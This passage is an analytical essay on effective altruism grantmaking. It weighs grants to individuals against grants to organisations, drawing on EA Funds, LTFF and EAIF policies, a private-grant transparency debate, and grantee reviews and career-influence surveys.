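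The post still appears to be vacant. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still listed *Head of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* on 11 November 2026, now without a deadline, and the fund's own page named no new head a few days later.

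## Is it better to fund individuals or organisations?

One argument for funding individuals is that a small sum can change what someone does. In its launch post for the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds wrote that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small. People who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job that does less good.

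Marius Hobbhahn began doing AI safety research on the side in 2022 with a personal grant from the LTFF, and he later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of deception. In Multiplier's 2026 post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving quotes him on why such grants mattered. He had wondered whether the move was financially responsible, but once he had a grant "there was no excuse anymore". He also found it motivating that someone thought he was good enough to bet on.

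Asya Bergal says she partly cherry-picked the people she quotes. Hobbhahn also credits MATS, a programme that gives new AI safety researchers mentors, which he joined before founding Apollo. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it. In the version of her piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bergal quotes someone else who credits a career development grant from Coefficient Giving and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance institute. That person would probably have entered the field eventually, but became useful much faster. In such a case, the grant's benefit is the time it saved, which may be a year or two rather than a whole career.

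Funders also don't know everyone worth funding. EA Funds argues that a lot of early funding starts with a funder who has an idea of what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to come from open applications for things it wouldn't have known to request. Open applications probably help individuals most, because an established organisation with communications staff is easy to find, while a person with a half-formed project may know nobody who could introduce them to a funder.

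Some organisations begin as small projects like these. For instance, full-time students at Stanford started MATS. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. EA Funds says it gave many organisations their first funding but doesn't say how many, so it is hard to tell how many small grants it takes to produce one organisation.

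### Are organisations scarcer than people?

EA Funds also argues in its launch post that AI safety has too few organisations to turn new money into jobs and projects. It cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Fellowships, courses, research programmes and upskilling grants already exist to develop people. If EA Funds is right, training one more researcher adds little when no organisation has room to hire them.

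The new fund still accepts individuals because organisations need founders. For most people, starting one means months of uncertain fundraising when they could have a safe job, and EA Funds thinks reliable early funding would persuade more of them to try. This answers the objection to funding individuals who want to start organisations, but not those who only want to study.

But most of the money for developing people also seems to go through organisations. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* puts Open Philanthropy's support for individuals' career plans at $7,486,651 for 2022–2025. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Even if all the career money had gone out that year, it would have been less than 5% of the team's total. A shortage of organisations therefore doesn't show that funders give individuals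 too much.

The argument may also apply less to EAIF, which works outside the field where EA Funds expects a lot of new money. Harris said in December 2024 that big projects often start small, and that EAIF was more likely to fund them at that stage. Funding an organisation that early may differ little in practice from funding its founder.

### Do people do better in a programme?

Organisations can also give people structure. Max Daniel had warned that many people miss this when they study alone. For example, Barnes and Zhang describe a $114,411 EAIF grant to Training for Good, which runs career programmes, for an eight-month fellowship for graduates who wanted to work on EU technology policy. Most of the money paid stipends for eight fellows on placements at think tanks, and some paid for a retreat.

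The fellowship's $114,411 comes to about $14,300 a fellow, or $1,800 a month. The $13,200 grant to one person choosing between three careers came to $2,200 a month and provided no placement or colleagues. The fellowship looks like better value, although its full cost may be higher, because the think tanks had to supervise the fellows and Training for Good may have paid some of its staff from other funds.

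Training for Good had already run the fellowship once, which gave some evidence that it worked. Three of the five fellows had permanent jobs in EU policy by the time Training for Good applied. At that rate, about five of eight new fellows would get such jobs, at a cost of roughly $24,000 per job.

Five people are too few to support that estimate, though. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The estimate is also based on counting every job as a result of the fellowship. Michelle Hutchinson, who investigated the grant, found the earlier fellows impressive, and impressive people who want to work in EU policy may well get there without a stipend. The solo grantee had not yet decided whether to work in policy, so a permanent policy job would be the wrong test of that grant. A fair comparison would follow similar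 applicants who received an individual grant, a fellowship or neither.

A programme also commits people to a direction. The managers worried that the fellowship might draw people to the EU who could have worked on US policy, which they thought might matter more. They disagreed about how serious this was. Someone with an individual grant can change course more easily, which is valuable if they don't yet know what to do.

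Organisations do not always keep better records than individuals. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals from organisations that help people into effective careers, it found wide differences in how applicants monitored their outcomes. It estimated that each dollar it recommended would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but called the numbers early and uncertain.

### Paperwork and legal risk

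One grant to an organisation can save a funder a lot of work. The fellowship needed one investigation and one payment, while eight grants to individuals would need eight of each. If every grant hypothetically cost $1,000 to process, that would add 7.6% to the cost of a $13,200 grant and less than 1% to the fellowship's. But some of the work passed to Training for Good, which had to select and pay the eight people itself.

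In the closure announcement from EA Funds, Caleb Parikh gave legal complexity as one of his reasons for leaving the LTFF. He said most of the fund's grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but many of the grants that excited him most were unusual, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy advocacy. Many of these took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. Over time he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around CEA's operations.

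The paperwork therefore takes up managers' time and also leads them to stop considering some good grants. Parikh gave no figures for either effect, so it is impossible to say how large a grant must be to justify the work. He thought CEA was making a reasonable trade-off, though not one he wanted to make himself. In a footnote, he said that grants to individuals "very much remain" within the new fund's scope, and that EA Funds and CEA were working on ways to make them easier.

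### Dependence on a few funders

Toon Alfrink, who had left the movement a few years earlier, replied to Harris's December 2024 call for applications that a few funders had wide discretion and a high, unpredictable bar. This, he argued, gave him no reason to pursue what he thought best and "all the incentive to just stick to the popular narrative". People in his position had few places to apply and no guarantee of money after the first round, so they might have to start again in another career after years of work. He said training people to avoid groupthink wouldn't help while their livelihoods depended on it.

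Harris agreed that his suggestions for better reasoning would do little about central control of money. He asked whether his ideas for diversifying funding would help more. These included raising money outside the movement, giving more people budgets for making grants, and making decisions more democratically. Alfrink thought they would help, but perhaps not enough to make effective altruism a career worth the risk. His own solution was to become financially independent of the movement, which most people who need a career grant can't do.

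Funding organisations instead would only partly solve this. Harris wrote that projects often depend on Open Philanthropy, which encourages them to defer to its views, and an employee of such a project feels some of the same pressure. But an employee has a contract and perhaps an employer with several donors, while someone on a six-month grant may depend entirely on one fund manager's next decision.

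Personal ties make that discretion harder to trust. One reader of the LTFF's closure announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money, because the field is so small. The reader thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

### How much should donors be able to see?

Donors can usually look up an organisation's staff and work. They can learn much less about one person's six months of study, and since November 2021 they may not learn who received the money. That month Asya Bergal, who then chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, and Jonas Vollmer announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) that applicants could decline to have a public report.

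Under the policy, declining a report would "very rarely" affect an individual's or new organisation's chances of funding, but it might slightly reduce those of an established organisation. If the managers were uncomfortable making a private grant with EA Funds money, they might ask to pass the application to private donors or other large funders.

Bergal explained that several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Someone might worry about future employers, for example, or need money for mental health support and not want that widely known. She wanted the LTFF to be a good default source of money for individuals, and thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

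Devon Fritz, one of several readers who objected, suggested as a compromise that the fund publish the purpose and total value of private grants without naming anyone, for instance by saying that $100,000 had gone to individuals' mental health in the last quarter. Fritz doubted that such grants were the best way to improve the long-term future and wanted to know about them before donating. Bergal liked the idea but thought grantees should be able to opt out of being counted in even very broad categories. She guessed that most would agree to be included.

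In April 2022 Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, told another worried donor that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders. He also said the funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgment. A reader, Robert Jones, pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, recommended EA Funds as one option for "most people". Jones wrote that most people are in no position to judge individual fund managers. Another reader came to the discussion in January 2025 after seeing a large undisclosed grant in an Animal Welfare Fund report.

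The Transformative AI Fund has since adopted something close to Fritz's compromise. It will leave private grants out of its public database but include them in aggregated reports that break grants down by cause and size. This seems a fair balance for individuals, who have more to lose from publicity than organisations. Donors would see what kinds of grants their money supports, but they still couldn't check how a particular grant turned out.

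### What happened to people who received grants?

The closest thing to an independent check is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which reviewed 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, then compared what he found with what he thought the grant had promised. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

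| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing but possibly right for a fund that takes risks. If all six grants with little information succeeded, the rate would be 74%. When he followed up on some grants, he found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

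He also noticed that people with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. This suggests that funders should let people show what they can do in unpaid work, then pay them to continue. Sempere said that approach has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Experienced people may also need a grant less.

The review can't show how much difference the grants made, because it has no comparison group. It also covers more than career grants. Sempere published two of the assessments, one of a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI and one of a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. He kept the others private, partly because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Later that month, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) counted two significant mistakes and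 about six minor ones in his review of the grants.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people with promising careers who were working on long-term risks, or interested in doing so, about what had helped them. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that staff and advisers chose whom to invite, and that 217 of the 242 people invited responded. Each received $200 for answering questions that probably took about three hours. The results mostly describe successes, since people who had tried such a career and left it were unlikely to be invited.

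The survey asked about 34 possible influences, and organisations received 60–70% of the credit. This is weak evidence for funding organisations over individuals, because the other items were books, blogs, online forums and local groups. Nobody could choose "a grant that let me leave my job", so a personal grant could only appear as credit to the funder or as a write-in answer.

Even the credit respondents gave to a funder was hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when respondents used the list, but only 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. Some may have been crediting it for organisations it had funded, and its staff could see who had given which answers. The staff suggested that readers should perhaps mostly ignore its ranking.

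Open Philanthropy also asked respondents which kinds of help would have been very useful. One option was scholarships or early financial support, which included money for students, independent work and new projects, as well as extra income, so the answers can't show how much respondents valued career grants in particular.

In the 2023 survey, 329 respondents each named the four most important influences on their careers without a list to choose from. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation her team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). She warns that the sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through the same organisations the survey was meant to assess, and that they knew who was asking.

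Neither EAIF nor the LTFF is on the published list, where the least common entries have five mentions each. Their absence doesn't show that their individual grants failed. If ten respondents had received such grants and four had named them, the grants would have been a major influence on 40% of recipients but only 1.2% of the sample. To measure the grants' effect, Coefficient Giving would need to report how many respondents had received one. Respondents influenced by university groups that EAIF funded would also probably credit the groups rather than EAIF.

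No published study appears to have followed EAIF's individual grantees. In 2021 Daniel and colleagues reported that they had accepted 71% of applications between May and August, excluding desk rejections and withdrawals. They said they might raise their funding bar if they learned that few grants had been large successes. They would have had to follow up with grantees to find out, but they were already so short of time that they had cut back their payout reports.
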